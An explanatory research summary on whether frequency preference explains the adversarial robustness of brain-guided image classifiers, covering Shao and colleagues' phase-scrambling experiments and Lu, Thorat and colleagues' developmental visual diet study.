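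In May 2026, Shao and colleagues tested whether a change in frequency preference could explain this gain. They measured frequency preference by a band's share of the PGD perturbations' energy. For each band, they compared the change in that share with the gain in robustness.

Robustness had its strongest rank correlation, 0.98, with the share of energy between 28 and 56 cycles, a range taken from Subramanian and colleagues as the human band. The correlation was 0.87 for frequencies below 3.5 cycles. More robust networks had a smaller share of the energy between 56 and 112 cycles (−0.81) and between 7 and 14 cycles (−0.67), so the pattern is more complicated than a shift from high to low frequencies. These correlations cover only ten networks. They also aren't independent, because the shares add up to 100%.

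When Shao and colleagues trained new networks to rely on the human band, robustness fell, even though the correlations alone would make that band the best explanation for the gain. They used the same phase scrambling as in their low-frequency training, but left the human band intact instead. The networks' preference moved to that band as intended, and altering 50% of the pictures reduced robustness more than altering 30%. Training on a mixture of pictures, some with the human band intact and others with only the lowest frequencies intact, also made the networks less robust than ordinary training did.

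In the reverse test, scrambling only the human band reduced robustness, but scrambling only the frequencies below 3.5 cycles reduced it more. The lowest frequencies therefore seem to matter more, which fits the small gains from training networks to prefer them.

Shao and colleagues conclude that a preference for the human band doesn't explain the robustness of brain-guided networks, and that a preference for low frequencies explains at most a small part. Changing the networks' frequency preference brought their internal representations little or no closer to the brain recordings. A network can apparently use the same frequencies as the brain without extracting the same information from them. They suggest that robustness comes instead from how a network arranges its representations, keeping different views of one object together and apart from other objects, but this experiment did not test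 that idea.

The result, from five training runs per condition, is strong evidence against the human-band explanation. It is less decisive about low frequencies in general, because all the networks were ResNet-18s with 50 ImageNet classes, and scrambling pictures is only one way to change a network's frequency preference. Shao and colleagues point to earlier work in which a fixed low-pass filter inside the network improved robustness, although such a filter can also make the attack's gradients less useful. A more direct test would be to train a brain-guided network while holding its frequency preference at the ordinary level. If the network remained robust, the shift in frequency preference would be unnecessary for its robustness.

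Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained networks on pictures that were initially blurred, nearly colourless and without faint detail, then improved during training as a child's vision does. Accuracy under the strongest PGD attack they tested rose from 11% to 39%. Blur alone raised shape bias only from 0.34 to 0.41, while removing faint detail alone raised it to 0.73. Removing faint detail was also the main source of the gain in robustness.

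To remove this detail, Lu and colleagues deleted the weakest waves in each picture. Most of these are high-frequency, so the method also favours low frequencies, and the experiment can't rule out frequency preference as a cause. But the method keeps strong fine waves, whereas a blur weakens fine waves regardless of their strength. Its much larger benefit suggests that networks gain more from learning to ignore faint patterns than from losing fine detail in general.
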